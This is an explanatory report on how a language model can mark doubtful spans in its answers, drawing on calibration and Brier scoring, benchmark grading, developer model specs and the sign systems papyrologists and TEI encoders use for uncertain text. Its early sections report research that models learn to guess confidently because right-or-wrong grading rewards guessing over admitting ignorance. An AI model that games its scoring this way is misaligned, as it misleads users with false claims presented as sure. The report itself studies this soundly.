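# Marking Uncertain Spans Inside a Language Model's Answer

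## Why mark doubt inside an answer

Marking uncertain spans in a language model's answer means putting a visible sign of doubt on the words that may be wrong and leaving the rest plain. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent answers to almost any question, and their mistakes read the same as the parts they get right. A model that is sure of most of an answer could also assert everything or refuse to answer, but both options are cruder. Marking only the doubtful part is a much older idea than language models. Scholars who edit damaged papyri print a dot under a letter they cannot read with certainty.

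Suppose someone asks a model about Ellen Harcastle, a botanist invented for this example. The model could make five claims about her, each with some probability of being right.

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| She was a botanist | 0.95 |
| She was born in Scotland | 0.95 |
| She studied at Edinburgh | 0.9 |
| She worked mainly on mosses | 0.9 |
| She died in 1931 | 0.4 |

The model could assert the lot:

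> Ellen Harcastle was a Scottish-born botanist who studied at Edinburgh and worked mainly on mosses. She died in 1931.

It could refuse:

> I don't have reliable information about Ellen Harcastle.

Or it could mark the weak point:

> Ellen Harcastle was a Scottish-born botanist who studied at Edinburgh and worked mainly on mosses. She died in 1931 (?).

If the five claims are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 0.29. So the first answer probably contains a mistake, and the reader can't tell where. A developer could have the model answer only when the whole answer is probably right. But the model would then withhold this answer, and the reader would lose four good claims because of one doubtful date.

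This result depends little on assuming that the claims are independent. They are surely correlated to some degree, since somebody who studied mosses is rather likely to have been a botanist. But the chance that all five are right cannot exceed the chance that the weakest one is right, which is 0.4. Longer answers are less likely to be entirely right even when no single claim is weak. Twenty independent claims, each with a 0.95 chance of being right, are all right only about 36% of the time.

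The model could instead drop the date and give only the other four claims. But the reader then couldn't tell whether it left the date out from doubt or for brevity, and would lose a useful lead, since a year with a 40% chance of being right is a good place to start looking. The model could also give a vaguer date, such as "around 1930", which it can state with more confidence. This works for dates and quantities but not for surnames.

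### Confidence and how to score it

In this report, a claim is the smallest statement in an answer that someone can check as true or false by itself. A span is a stretch of text, from a single word to a sentence, that can carry its own mark. For example, "1931" is a span in the claim "She died in 1931". A mark is any visible sign of doubt on a span, such as a symbol, tag, number, colour or hedging phrase. Abstention means declining a question or leaving a claim out. Confidence is the probability, stated or estimated, that a span is correct.

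Confidence can be judged on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of such statements that prove correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 900 of every 1,000 statements it makes at 0.9 confidence should be correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct spans from wrong ones, regardless of the exact values. The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct statement and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better.

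Suppose a biographer checks the five claims and finds the first four right and the date wrong. Here is how four sets of stated confidences would fare.

| Stated confidence | Right claims expected (actual: 4) | Separates the wrong claim? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 4.1 | Yes | 0.037 |
| 0.8 for every claim | 4.0 | No | 0.160 |
| 1 for every claim | 5.0 | No | 0.200 |
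| 0.5 for the first four, 0.1 for the date | 2.1 | Yes | 0.202 |

For the first row the sum is 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.185, and a fifth of that is 0.037. The second row works like a blanket disclaimer, giving every claim the same confidence. That confidence matches the overall success rate exactly but is useless for finding the error. The last row singles out the date perfectly, yet scores slightly worse than flat assertion because the model gave far too little confidence to the four true claims. Five statements are far too few to judge calibration, and a real test needs hundreds.

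The Brier score also gives a model the lowest expected penalty when it states its real confidence. If the model's real confidence in the date is 0.4 and it states 0.4, it can expect a penalty of 0.24. Stating 1 raises the expected penalty to 0.6, stating 0 raises it to 0.4, and any other stated confidence also raises it above 0.24.

### Why models guess

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. After "She died in" it might give 1931 a probability of 40% and spread the rest over other years. Whichever year it picks will look the same in the text as a token that had a probability of 99%.

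Those probabilities come from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind of answer more likely. If guesses score higher than "I don't know", the model learns to guess.

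*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a team at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, opens with a demonstration. The team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Pretraining causes some of a model's false answers. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one that rarely appears in its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting errors. Roughly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They think a finished system could still avoid false answers. For example, a program with a database of facts and a calculator, which replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never make anything up. A pretrained model's probabilities can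 also indicate how likely it is to be wrong. The paper reprints OpenAI's charts of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities closely matched its success rate before reinforcement learning, and less closely afterwards.

Later training doesn't teach models to admit ignorance, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way answers are graded. If a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and an error loses c points, then answering with confidence p has an expected score of p − c(1 − p). This is above zero when p is greater than c/(1 + c), so a model should answer only above 0.5 confidence if the penalty is 1, and only above 0.9 if it is 9. With no penalty the threshold is zero, and any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a model that is 40% confident that Ellen Harcastle died in 1931 has an expected score of 0.4 for answering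 "1931" and 0 for saying it doesn't know.

Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing over a whole test. Suppose two models can each reliably answer sixty of a hundred questions. One abstains on the remaining forty, and the other guesses and gets four right. The guessing model scores 64 to the other's 60, because its 36 false answers carry no penalty. If each error lost a point, it would score 28 and the abstaining model would still score 60.

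Most tests grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found this in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a fabrication. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model can still gain points by guessing when its search finds nothing useful.

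Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question to answer only if more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3) and 9 for t = 0.9. Some national exams have long worked this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the rule added to the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on, because they expect a few specialised honesty tests to have little influence among all the others. They also want the threshold stated openly. If the penalty is unstated, either a cautious model or a bold one could score higher, depending on what the penalty is, whereas a model given the threshold can adjust to it.

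The mathematics of guessing is beyond dispute (the paper calls its own proof trivial), and the count of benchmarks is easy to check. The causal claim has weaker support. Leaderboards plausibly shape what developers train for, and so how models behave, but the paper reports no model that guessed less after training under changed scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and adds that reward models (programs that stand in for human graders during training) create a similar pressure by favouring long and confident replies. It also offers more argument than testing. Experiments that change the reward itself are better evidence.

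The scheme also has a gap when it is applied to long answers. Kalai and colleagues count a long response, such as a biography, as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, though they grant that degrees of error would be more natural. With a penalty of 1, the whole answer about the botanist has an expected score of 0.29 − 0.71, or −0.42, so the model should refuse. If each claim is scored separately, the first four have a combined expected score of 3.4 and the date has −0.2, so the model should give the four and omit the date. That is a clear improvement, but neither version can score "1931 (?)" as a doubtful claim, because a claim can only be right, wrong or missing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories leave out hedging and other ways to signal doubt. The Brier score can take account of such doubt because it accepts any confidence between 0 and 1.

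### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, where OpenAI publishes its intentions for its models, gives detailed rules on expressing doubt (OpenAI, 2025). The assistant should voice uncertainty whenever that would, or should, change what the user does, and more plainly when the stakes are high. It should use everyday phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure" and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. When unsure of a quantity, it should round or give a range. For example, "over 100" extinct species of large animals is acceptable, but "127" is a violation. If it is unsure of a significant part of a response, it can put a qualifier near that part or at the end. Putting it near that part effectively marks a span, but the rule allows either placement.

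OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. A marked "1931" has a 0.4 chance of being better than no answer and a 0.6 chance of being worse, but the ranking doesn't show how much better or worse. Under the guessing formula, marking the date at a confidence of 0.4 is better than leaving it out if a marked error does less than two thirds as much harm as a marked truth does good. This condition probably holds for a reader who sees the question mark and looks the year up, because that reader loses only a few minutes to an error. It probably doesn't hold for a reader who ignores question marks. The case for marks therefore depends heavily on which kind of reader is more common.

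OpenAI has since changed the Spec. An August 2026 update removed outdated guidance and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI introduced the current edition on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This edition drops much of the detailed style guidance and is built around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 rules are probably still a fair guide to what the company wants.

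*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants its models to have, asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and to avoid conveying beliefs with "more or less confidence than it actually has". This rules out understating confidence as well as overstating it. Anthropic also counts deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or to placate people, as a breach of honesty.

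The constitution doesn't prescribe marks on spans, but a long answer would probably need something like them to meet the standard. If the model adds "some of these details may be wrong" to the botanist's biography, it conveys too little confidence in four claims and too much in the fifth. Blanket caveats also have a practical drawback. OpenAI listed fewer unnecessary caveats among the improvements in its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, saying they can interrupt a conversation.

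All of this describes what the companies want. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target and does not claim that the company's models already meet it.

### How often current models guess

The best ongoing measure of how models actually behave comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's benchmark, which asks factual questions across fields such as law, health and software engineering and lets models abstain without penalty. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the scheme above with a penalty of 1. A separate figure, the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. It measures how often a model that lacks the answer gives a false one anyway.

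On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, the models least likely to give a false answer when they didn't have the right one were Google's Gemini 4 Argon (4%), Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) and Command A+ (14%). These figures predate the models that came out in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers but is not among the three. It answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, which implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. So when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a false one roughly two times in three.

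Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. That score and its 11% rate imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and only about 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 is therefore better if there is no penalty for errors, and Carbon is better if each error loses more than about half a point. A model can also get a low rate by declining questions or answering them partially. Gemini 4 Argon's net score is outside the top three, so it can't have answered many more than 48% of the questions correctly, and it must have declined or partially answered most of the others.

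These models can clearly hold back, and some do so most of the time. It is harder to tell whether they have improved. In an earlier snapshot from Artificial Analysis, taken when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the most right answers, the lowest rate was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20. But the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the drop from 17% to 4% reflects changes in both the models and the test. Because the benchmark sorts each response into correct, partial, wrong or not attempted, its scores also don't show whether a model that did answer marked the right parts of its answer as uncertain.

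## The signs editors use for doubtful, restored and missing text

Since antiquity, editors have marked doubtful text without removing it. Aristarchus, who headed the library at Alexandria in the second century BC, put a dash, the obelos, in the margin beside lines of Homer he doubted. An asterisk marked a line that also appeared elsewhere, and an arrowhead, the diple, marked a line he discussed in a separate commentary. *Tautologies and Transpositions* (Schironi, 2017) describes this system and shows how easily such signs end up beside the wrong lines. In a tenth-century manuscript of the *Iliad*, the signs for a repeated idea stand beside two groups of three lines that hardly repeat each other. Schironi favours an older suggestion that the signs belong three lines higher, where the repetition is plain. Most ancient readers probably never saw any signs. *Aristarchus and 'Everyman's' Homer*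 (McNamee, 1981) reports them in only seventeen of about five hundred surviving papyrus texts of the *Iliad*.

By the early twentieth century editors had many signs but had not agreed on what they meant. Van Groningen (1932), in *De signis criticis in edendo adhibendis*, complained that one page of a book could quote an ancient author, a papyrus document and an inscription, and show uncertain text in three different ways. Square brackets were the worst case, because editors of literary works put them around words in the manuscripts that they thought someone had inserted later, while editors of papyri put them around missing words that they had restored. If an author's works survived partly in medieval manuscripts and partly on papyri, a single volume could use square brackets in both senses.

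Papyrologists met at Leiden in September 1931 and agreed on twelve rules, which became known as the Leiden system. They tried to change existing habits as little as possible, and hoped that editors of literary texts and inscriptions would adopt the rules too. Current practice is still based on them, though editors differ over details. In *Guidelines for Editing Papyri*, Fournet, Ast and colleagues set out a modern version, which they presented to the international association of papyrologists in 2022.

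### One damaged line

Here is a line from an invented tax receipt, in English for convenience. The papyrus has two holes, some rubbed ink and a torn right-hand edge, and the scribe made two slips. An editor might print the line like this:

> Ṃarius has p[aid] to the {the} coll(ector) ⟨of⟩ taxes ... drachmas [....] year for [- - -]

| In the edition | What the editor saw | What the editor inferred | What the reader can rely on |
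|---|---|---|---|
| Ṃ | A damaged letter that could be M or D | M, because other receipts name a Marius | A letter stood here, and its traces fit an M |
| p[aid] | A p, then a hole about three letters wide | "aid", from the wording of similar receipts | The p and the rough size of the hole |
| {the} | "the" a second time | The scribe repeated it by accident | The papyrus has "the" twice |
| coll(ector) | "coll" and an abbreviation stroke | The full word | The scribe wrote only "coll" |
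| ⟨of⟩ | "taxes" straight after "coll", with no damage between them | The scribe forgot a word | The papyrus never had "of" here |
| ... | Ink from three letters | How many letters there were | Three letters stood here, identity unknown |
| [....] | A hole about four letters wide | How many letters it held | About four letters are missing |
| [- - -] | A torn edge | The line went on | Text is missing, and nobody knows how much |

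The 1931 rule calls for a dot under any letter so damaged that, without the context, an editor could read it in more than one way. The dot stays even if the context settles the reading. Fournet and colleagues give the example of a name that begins with four damaged letters and could be Cornelius or Aurelius. The next word is the name of the man's father, and other documents mention a Cornelius with that father, so the editor prints Cornelius and dots all four letters. The dot records only the state of the ink, and an editor who is 99% sure of the name on other grounds should still use it. The dot, which Van Groningen called "the papyrologist's conscience", shows other scholars which letters to look at again.

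Not every ambiguous letter gets a dot. In some Byzantine handwriting the Greek letters gamma and tau look alike even when the ink is undamaged, and Fournet and colleagues advise against dotting them. But an editor may dot a perfectly preserved letter if the scribe wrote it so oddly that nobody could recognise it out of context.

The three dots after "taxes" look like an ellipsis, so papyrologists prefer to print them below the line. They mark three letters that survive only as traces of ink, and a better photograph might make them readable. The four dots in brackets mark letters lost with the papyrus, which a photograph can't recover. The counts are useful even where the letters are unreadable. A three-letter number of drachmas is probably two, six or ten. The missing four-letter word before "year" could be "this", "last" or "each", so the editor leaves the gap open.

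Such counts are estimates, because letters vary in width. An editor can print a range, such as "2–3" between the brackets, or "c. 6", which means five, six or seven letters. If the length is unknown, the editor prints dashes or leaves the bracket open. A question mark after an open bracket means the editor doesn't know whether anything is missing, for example because the papyrus may have broken just where the line ended.

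Fournet and colleagues say that restorations should be as probable as possible. "Paid" meets this standard because similar receipts all use the same phrase. "This" doesn't meet it, so the editor should normally suggest it in the commentary. An editor who wants it in the text can print "[this?] year", which means that the letters are gone and their restoration is doubtful.

Other brackets mark missing letters restored on better evidence than a parallel phrase, and the type of bracket shows the kind of evidence. If a second copy of the same receipt survives with the word "paid" intact, the editor prints p⌞aid⌟. Fournet and colleagues reserve these half brackets for letters restored from drafts, duplicates and other versions of the same document, or from ink that left a mirror image on another part of it. If an earlier editor read "paid" before that piece of papyrus was lost, and no photograph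 exists, the word appears as p⌈aid⌉.

The signs for mistakes distinguish the editor's corrections from the scribe's. Braces around the second "the" mean that the editor rejects it. If the scribe had crossed the word out, the editor would print ⟦the⟧. The editor added ⟨of⟩, while \of/ would be a word that the scribe added above the line. Editors use angle brackets and braces only for slips of the pen. They keep a spelling that reflects how people spoke and give the standard form in a note.

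Round brackets mark the part of an abbreviation that the editor has filled in. If the editor isn't sure of the word, "coll(ector?)" shows a tentative expansion and "coll( )" offers none. The position of the question mark matters when a scribe uses a symbol for a whole word. Suppose a symbol stood for "drachmas" in the receipt. Fournet and colleagues would print "(drachmas?)" if the symbol were hard to make out, and "(drachmas)?" if it were clear but its meaning were unknown. Some editors instead dot every letter of the expanded word, but then the reader can't tell whether the editor doubts what the symbol is or what it means.

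### Corrupt passages and rival readings

Editors put a dagger on each side of a passage they think is corrupt and can't repair. The letters are usually legible, but the text makes no sense. For example, a medieval copy of a play might clearly read "The king drank his grolm at dawn", which an editor would print as "The king drank his †grolm† at dawn". Thebarum Fabula's *Loci desperati* (2021), from a digital project at the University of Santiago de Compostela, shows daggers around the meaningless "spfh". Underdots, by contrast, mark doubtful letters, usually in a word that makes sense.

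Editors mark corrupt passages with a dagger in literary texts, but report them in the notes when editing documents. The Leiden rules allowed a cross in the margin of literary texts but not of documents, because scribes often drew crosses of their own and readers would have confused the two. For inscriptions, EpiDoc's *Clear but incomprehensible letters* describes a milder sign. The editor prints letters in capitals if they are easy to read but the editor can't tell what word they belong to. Capitals don't imply that the text is wrong, since the letters might be part of a valid name that nobody has seen before.

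The notes under an edited text are called the apparatus. Fournet and colleagues explain that an editor needs one because the text has to reproduce the papyrus faithfully, errors included, and also make sense to people who aren't papyrologists. These aims conflict, so the editor moves some of the information into the notes. For a document, the scribe's misspelling stays in the text and the apparatus gives the standard form. For a literary work, van Groningen prescribes putting the correction in the text and the faulty reading in the apparatus, because the author presumably wrote correctly and later copyists introduced the errors.

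The apparatus also lists rival readings and their sources. Suppose a scholar named Hall first published the receipt and read the name as Darius, and another named Brandt later corrected it to Marius. The note might be:

> Marius Brandt : Darius Hall

A reader who distrusts Brandt can go back to Hall. Papyri.info's *Text Leiden+ Documentation*, the manual for an online database of papyri, has a similar example. The text gives the name Antoninus, and the apparatus credits that reading to a 2008 article by N. Gonis and records that the previous edition had Aurelius.

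When a work survives in several manuscripts, the apparatus shows where they disagree. TEI's *Critical Apparatus* illustrates this with the opening of the Wife of Bath's Prologue from Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*, which begins with "Experience" in one manuscript, "Experiment" in another and "Eryment" in a third. An editor may be able to read every letter in all three and still doubt which version Chaucer wrote. Dots under hard-to-read letters would not show this doubt.

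An apparatus can also record several possible readings without preferring one. Joyce Reynolds, the editor of one inscription, wrote that the remains of its last letter fit seven different Greek letters. EpiDoc's *Ambiguous Characters with Alternatives Offered* (2025) encodes all seven, whereas a single underdotted letter would have shown only one of them.

### The same line in machine-readable form

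Printed signs are compact, but a program can't easily tell a bracket around a restoration from a bracket around anything else. The Text Encoding Initiative (TEI) publishes guidelines for tagging texts so that programs can process them. EpiDoc is an adaptation of TEI for inscriptions and papyri. In EpiDoc, the receipt looks like this:

```xml
<lb n="1"/><unclear>M</unclear>arius has
p<supplied reason="lost">aid</supplied> to the
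<surplus>the</surplus> <expan>coll<ex>ector</ex></expan>
<supplied reason="omitted">of</supplied> taxes
<gap reason="illegible" quantity="3" unit="character"/> drachmas
<gap reason="lost" quantity="4" unit="character"/> year for
<gap reason="lost" extent="unknown" unit="character"/>
```

Each tag encloses the text it describes, except for `lb`, which marks the start of a line, and `gap`, which stands where there is no text to enclose. The words inside a tag, such as `reason` and `quantity`, are attributes that add detail. The restored "aid" and the forgotten "of" both have the tag `supplied` because the editor provided them, but their `reason` attributes differ. On Papyri.info, an editor can type `[.4]` to produce the whole tag for four lost letters.

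A doubtful restoration takes one more attribute, `cert`, short for certainty. If the editor decided to print "this" before "year", the tag would be:

```xml
<supplied reason="lost" cert="low">this</supplied> year
```

This prints as "[this(?)] year" in the style of the Duke Databank, a large collection of papyrus texts, following the pattern in *Editorial restoration* (Tupman and Bodard, 2026). Other styles can print the same tag differently. *Illegible Characters, Quantity Unknown* (Vanderbilt and Tupman, 2026) shows one tag that appears as a question mark between dots in one house style and as "-ca.?-" in another. Editors can therefore record a doubt separately from how it appears on the page. An application that displays a model's answers could likewise store a confidence for each span and choose later whether to show it as a question mark, as a colour or not at all.

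Rival readings go in an `app` tag, for apparatus. It holds the preferred reading in `lem` and the others in `rdg`:

```xml
<app type="editorial">
  <lem resp="Brandt"><unclear>M</unclear>arius</lem>
  <rdg>Darius</rdg>
</app>
```

The `resp` attribute names the person responsible for the correction. A program could use it to collect every reading Brandt proposed, which would take a person months to do from printed notes.

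Projects can use the same tag in different ways. TEI defines `unclear` broadly, to cover anything a transcriber can't be certain of because it is illegible or inaudible. EpiDoc restricts it to the meaning of the underdot. Thebarum Fabula also uses it for passages between daggers, including ones where every letter may be legible. A count of `unclear` tags across all three would therefore combine different kinds of doubt.

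### Misread, or wrongly tagged?

Encoders also add interpretations of their own, and those can be wrong even if the transcription is perfect. TEI's *Certainty, Precision, and Responsibility* works through an invented example: "Elizabeth went to Essex. She had always liked Essex." An encoder has tagged "Essex" as a place, but it could also be the Earl of Essex. The `certainty` element records the doubt:

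```xml
Elizabeth went to <placeName xml:id="e1">Essex</placeName>.
<certainty target="#e1" locus="name" degree="0.6"/>
<certainty target="#e1" locus="name"
  assertedValue="persName" degree="0.4"/>
```

The `target` attribute points to the word "Essex". `locus` identifies the aspect in doubt, and here its value is `name`, meaning the name of the tag, so the word itself is not in doubt. `degree` is a probability from 0 to 1, and the encoder gives a 60% chance that "Essex" is a place. In the last line, `assertedValue` gives the alternative, a personal name, which has the remaining 40%.

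If the encoder suspected a misreading, `locus` would be set to `value`, which refers to the content. In another TEI example, someone has transcribed a hard-to-read sentence as "I have a bun". The encoder gives "gun" a probability of 0.8 because it makes more sense in a holdup.

The boundaries of a span can be doubtful too. In "Ernest went to old Saybrook", the last word could name a person or a place, and the place could be "Saybrook" or "Old Saybrook". The encoder gives a 0.6 probability that it is a person and, if so, a 0.9 probability that the name starts at "Saybrook", which makes 0.54 for a person named Saybrook. A place named Saybrook and a place named Old Saybrook each get 0.2. The remaining 0.06 is for a person whose name starts somewhere else, which the encoder doesn't specify.

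Doubts can also depend on each other. If the two mentions of Essex were independent, there would be a 48% chance that one was the county and the other the earl (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), but the encoder thinks both must mean the same thing. The `given` attribute makes the second doubt conditional on the first, so that if the first "Essex" is a place, the second is too with probability 1. The claims about the botanist in the previous section were correlated in the same way, and separate question marks on two of them would not show whether they would be right or wrong together.

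An encoder can also state one degree of confidence for a whole class of tags, such as 0.3 for every personal name in a document, and then a higher one for the parts that someone has checked. This resembles a blanket disclaimer, but it covers only the kind of statement that is unreliable.

TEI's numerical degrees of certainty look more like forecasts than the printed signs do, but they are subjective, and the notation doesn't require them to be consistent. TEI's own example of rival expansions for the abbreviation SGML assigns 0.9 to the real one, "Standard Generalized Markup Language", and 0.5 to a joke. The two probabilities add up to 1.4, when they should total at most 1 if only one expansion can be right. The example is probably careless, but a program reading the tags couldn't determine which number to lower.

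### Kind, degree, extent, cause and responsibility

The question mark in "1931 (?)" shows which part of the botanist's biography is doubtful, but not why. The model might have found two sources that disagree, or guessed from the dates of her publications. TEI lets an editor record several such facts separately.

TEI distinguishes uncertainty from imprecision. An encoder can tag "early in the 1930s" with 1930 as the earliest year and 1935 as the latest, and may be completely sure of that range even though the phrase is vague. An exact year can be doubtful, and the encoder marks that doubt with the `certainty` element. So of the two ways to date the botanist's death, "around 1930" is imprecise and "1931 (?)" is uncertain. TEI has a separate `precision` element for imprecision, which can apply to just one end of a range. If something happened "about 50 years after the death of Augustus", the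 encoder can treat the start of the range, AD 14, as precise and the end, AD 64, as rough.

Editors can record their certainty about a reading as a word or a number. Transcribers following UNF DHI's *Doubts, Comments and Editorial Additions*, the rules of a digital humanities project, rate their certainty as low, medium or high. They mark the signature "J. Henderson" as low and add that the handwriting is difficult. Choosing one of three words is quicker than choosing a number from 0 to 1, and people probably do it more consistently. But calculating a Brier score requires numbers, so someone would first have to decide what probability each word stands for.

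An encoder can record the extent of a gap as an exact length, a minimum and maximum, or a single figure marked as approximate, depending on how well the editor knows how much text is missing. According to EpiDoc, the Duke Databank treats the length of any gap of more than eight characters as approximate, even if the editor printed ten separate dots for ten missing characters.

The `reason` attribute records the cause of the doubt. In the receipt, it distinguishes between rubbed ink, a hole and a scribe's oversight. Some projects also record what caused the damage. Lyon in Mourning, whose documentation covers damaged manuscripts, allows an `agent` attribute for causes such as mildew, smoke or rubbing at the edges of a page. For sound recordings, Henze-Digital's *unclear (hendiAll)* gives the example of the name "Nathalie", which a transcriber half heard over background noise.

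Editors can record who is responsible for each doubtful decision about a text. In TEI's last version of the Saybrook sentence, one person, RC, transcribed an illegible word as "Saybrook", and another, PMWR, decided that it was somebody's name. A `respons` element records each person's part. A reader who thinks Ernest was visiting a town can then dispute PMWR's decision and still accept RC's reading.

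## How editors' signs have failed and been reformed

The underdot has a precise definition, but editors have not used it that way. Youtie (1966), in *Text and Context in Transcribing Papyri*, asked what editors mean by it and found no firm answer in the published papyri. Editors sometimes dot a letter when the remaining ink doesn't match any known form of it, and sometimes when the ink would suit several letters. A reader can safely conclude only that something about the traces bothered the editor.

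The dot also doesn't show how uncertain an editor is. An editor who is 55% sure of the M in "Marius" and one who is 95% sure print the same sign. Editors also disagree about which letters to dot. Youtie thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, for people looking at the same papyrus to agree, and said that an editor can't even agree with himself from one day to the next. He attributed the differences to personality. Two editors often agree on every word of a text and still dot different letters, and he advised readers to give more weight to the agreement about the words. He gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how large the disagreements were.

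Youtie reports that many lines printed without dots, which should mean that the editor was sure of every letter, later proved partly or wholly wrong. He traced this to the way people read damaged writing. The editor works out what the scribe was probably trying to say, predicts the next words and checks whether the ink could fit them. If it could, the editor accepts the prediction as the reading. An editor who has misunderstood the scribe goes through the same steps, and may feel no doubt to record when a wrong word happens to fit the ink.

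When a line is full of dots, Youtie suspected that the editor has strained to keep the sense going and is offering "almost surely a reconstruction". Although the dots in "Ṃạṛịụṣ" mark each of the six letters as doubtful, the editor may have made a single guess at the name and then checked that no trace ruled it out. If the guess is wrong, several letters are probably wrong together. Youtie still didn't want readers to throw such passages out, because he considered consistent meaning the best guarantee of correctness there is.

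Editors of inscriptions had similar trouble. Dow (1969) proposes reforms to the Leiden system in *Conventions in Editing*, and says the theory of dots is clear but the practice is "often delinquent". Some of the worst misuse involved inscriptions that survive only in an old handmade copy. A modern editor who changed a letter in the copy might put a dot under the new one. In extreme cases the dot meant only that the copyist had seen some letter there, possibly one that looked nothing like the printed letter.

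### Marking the evidence or the final probability

Dow upheld the Leiden rule that editors should ignore context when deciding whether to dot a letter, because he thought they should not decide for their readers which contexts are decisive. W. K. Pritchett, who had published a collection of bad dotting in 1955, also upheld the rule. Dow also opposed dots under letters that are damaged but identifiable, since readers could not then tell damage from doubt. For example, the upper right corner of a Greek pi (Π) is enough to identify it, so the editor prints no dot.

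Youtie, by contrast, thought that reading letter by letter was bound to fail, because papyri have too many holes and smudges, and even people reading a newspaper supply most of it from expectation. An editor who dots the M in "Marius" has probably used the name to recognise the M, and must then imagine seeing the letter without the name. The two views are partly compatible, since Youtie describes how editors find a reading, while Pritchett and Dow prescribe what to print afterwards. But Pritchett and Dow's rule requires editors to set aside what they know, and Youtie's remark about editors who disagree with themselves suggests that they aren't very good at it.

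The rule depends on whether a mark is meant to show how strong the direct evidence is or how likely the reading is to be right once the editor has considered everything. Suppose that traces like those on the invented tax receipt are twice as likely to come from an M as from a D, and that other receipts make the name Marius fifty times as likely as Darius. Multiplying the two gives odds of 100 to 1 for Marius, or about 99%. An editor who marks the strength of the direct evidence would dot the letter, because odds of 2 to 1 don't settle it, while an editor who marks the final probability would leave it plain.

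A reader who only wants to know who paid the tax is better off with the plain M, since a dot would suggest a doubt that barely exists. But suppose a historian later discovers that a Darius lived in the same village and paid the same tax, so that the two names start out equally likely. The odds for Marius then fall to 2 to 1, or 67%. The historian would have known to recheck the letter if it had a dot, but the plain M gives no reason to. The plain M also misleads anyone who wants to use the receipt as new evidence that Marius lived there, because the editor already relied on his living there to read the name.

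Editors of papyri can avoid the choice by printing the text twice. *P. Oxy. 53* (1986), a volume of papyri from the Egyptian town of Oxyrhynchus, distinguishes a diplomatic transcript, which records the writing letter by letter, from a reconstruction. A letter dotted in the transcript may appear undotted in the reconstruction if the context justifies it. Editors who print only one version still sometimes follow the evidence rule. For example, a note in Trismegistos' *TM 13074*, an entry in an online papyrus database, describes dotted letters as "legible in context only".

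### What may go inside square brackets

Marking only the evidence works less well for restorations. The letters between square brackets are all missing or unreadable, so the direct evidence for each is the same, little more than the size of the gap. The "v" in "resol[v]ed" and an invented clause of forty letters get the same sign. Restoration is also very common. Dow estimated that the average Greek inscription, leaving aside one common type of gravestone, has lost more than half its text. Scholars accepted the sign itself but argued about what an editor could put inside it, and Dow set out two extreme positions.

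He named the strict one after J. Kirchner, an editor of Athenian inscriptions who mostly followed it. The editor restores a phrase only if plenty of other inscriptions support it and no relevant ones differ. Everything in brackets is then supposed to be certain, and the editor takes the blame if it isn't. A reader with no special knowledge can rely on such a text. But likely, unproven suggestions go into the commentary, sometimes so many that they amount to a second text, and students end up pencilling them into the first. Dow also feared that if brackets always meant certainty, less scrupulous editors would use them to pass off their guesses as certain.

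B. D. Meritt and M. F. McGregor, who worked together on an edition of the Athenian tribute lists (records of payments by Athens' allies), let editors print conjectural restorations as well. Meritt argued in 1940 that writing out an interpretation of a broken decree as continuous Greek makes it much easier to follow and check, and shows that the proposed meaning could have fitted on the stone. In a 1943 review McGregor agreed and added that even wrong restorations prompt other scholars to find better ones, so the text gradually gets closer to the truth. In the meantime, he thought, the brackets protect an intelligent reader. He conceded that epigraphists (scholars of inscriptions) were at fault when they based detailed history on their own tentative restorations, and that the field needed some way to tell these from established ones, but he hesitated to add another bracket or colour of ink.

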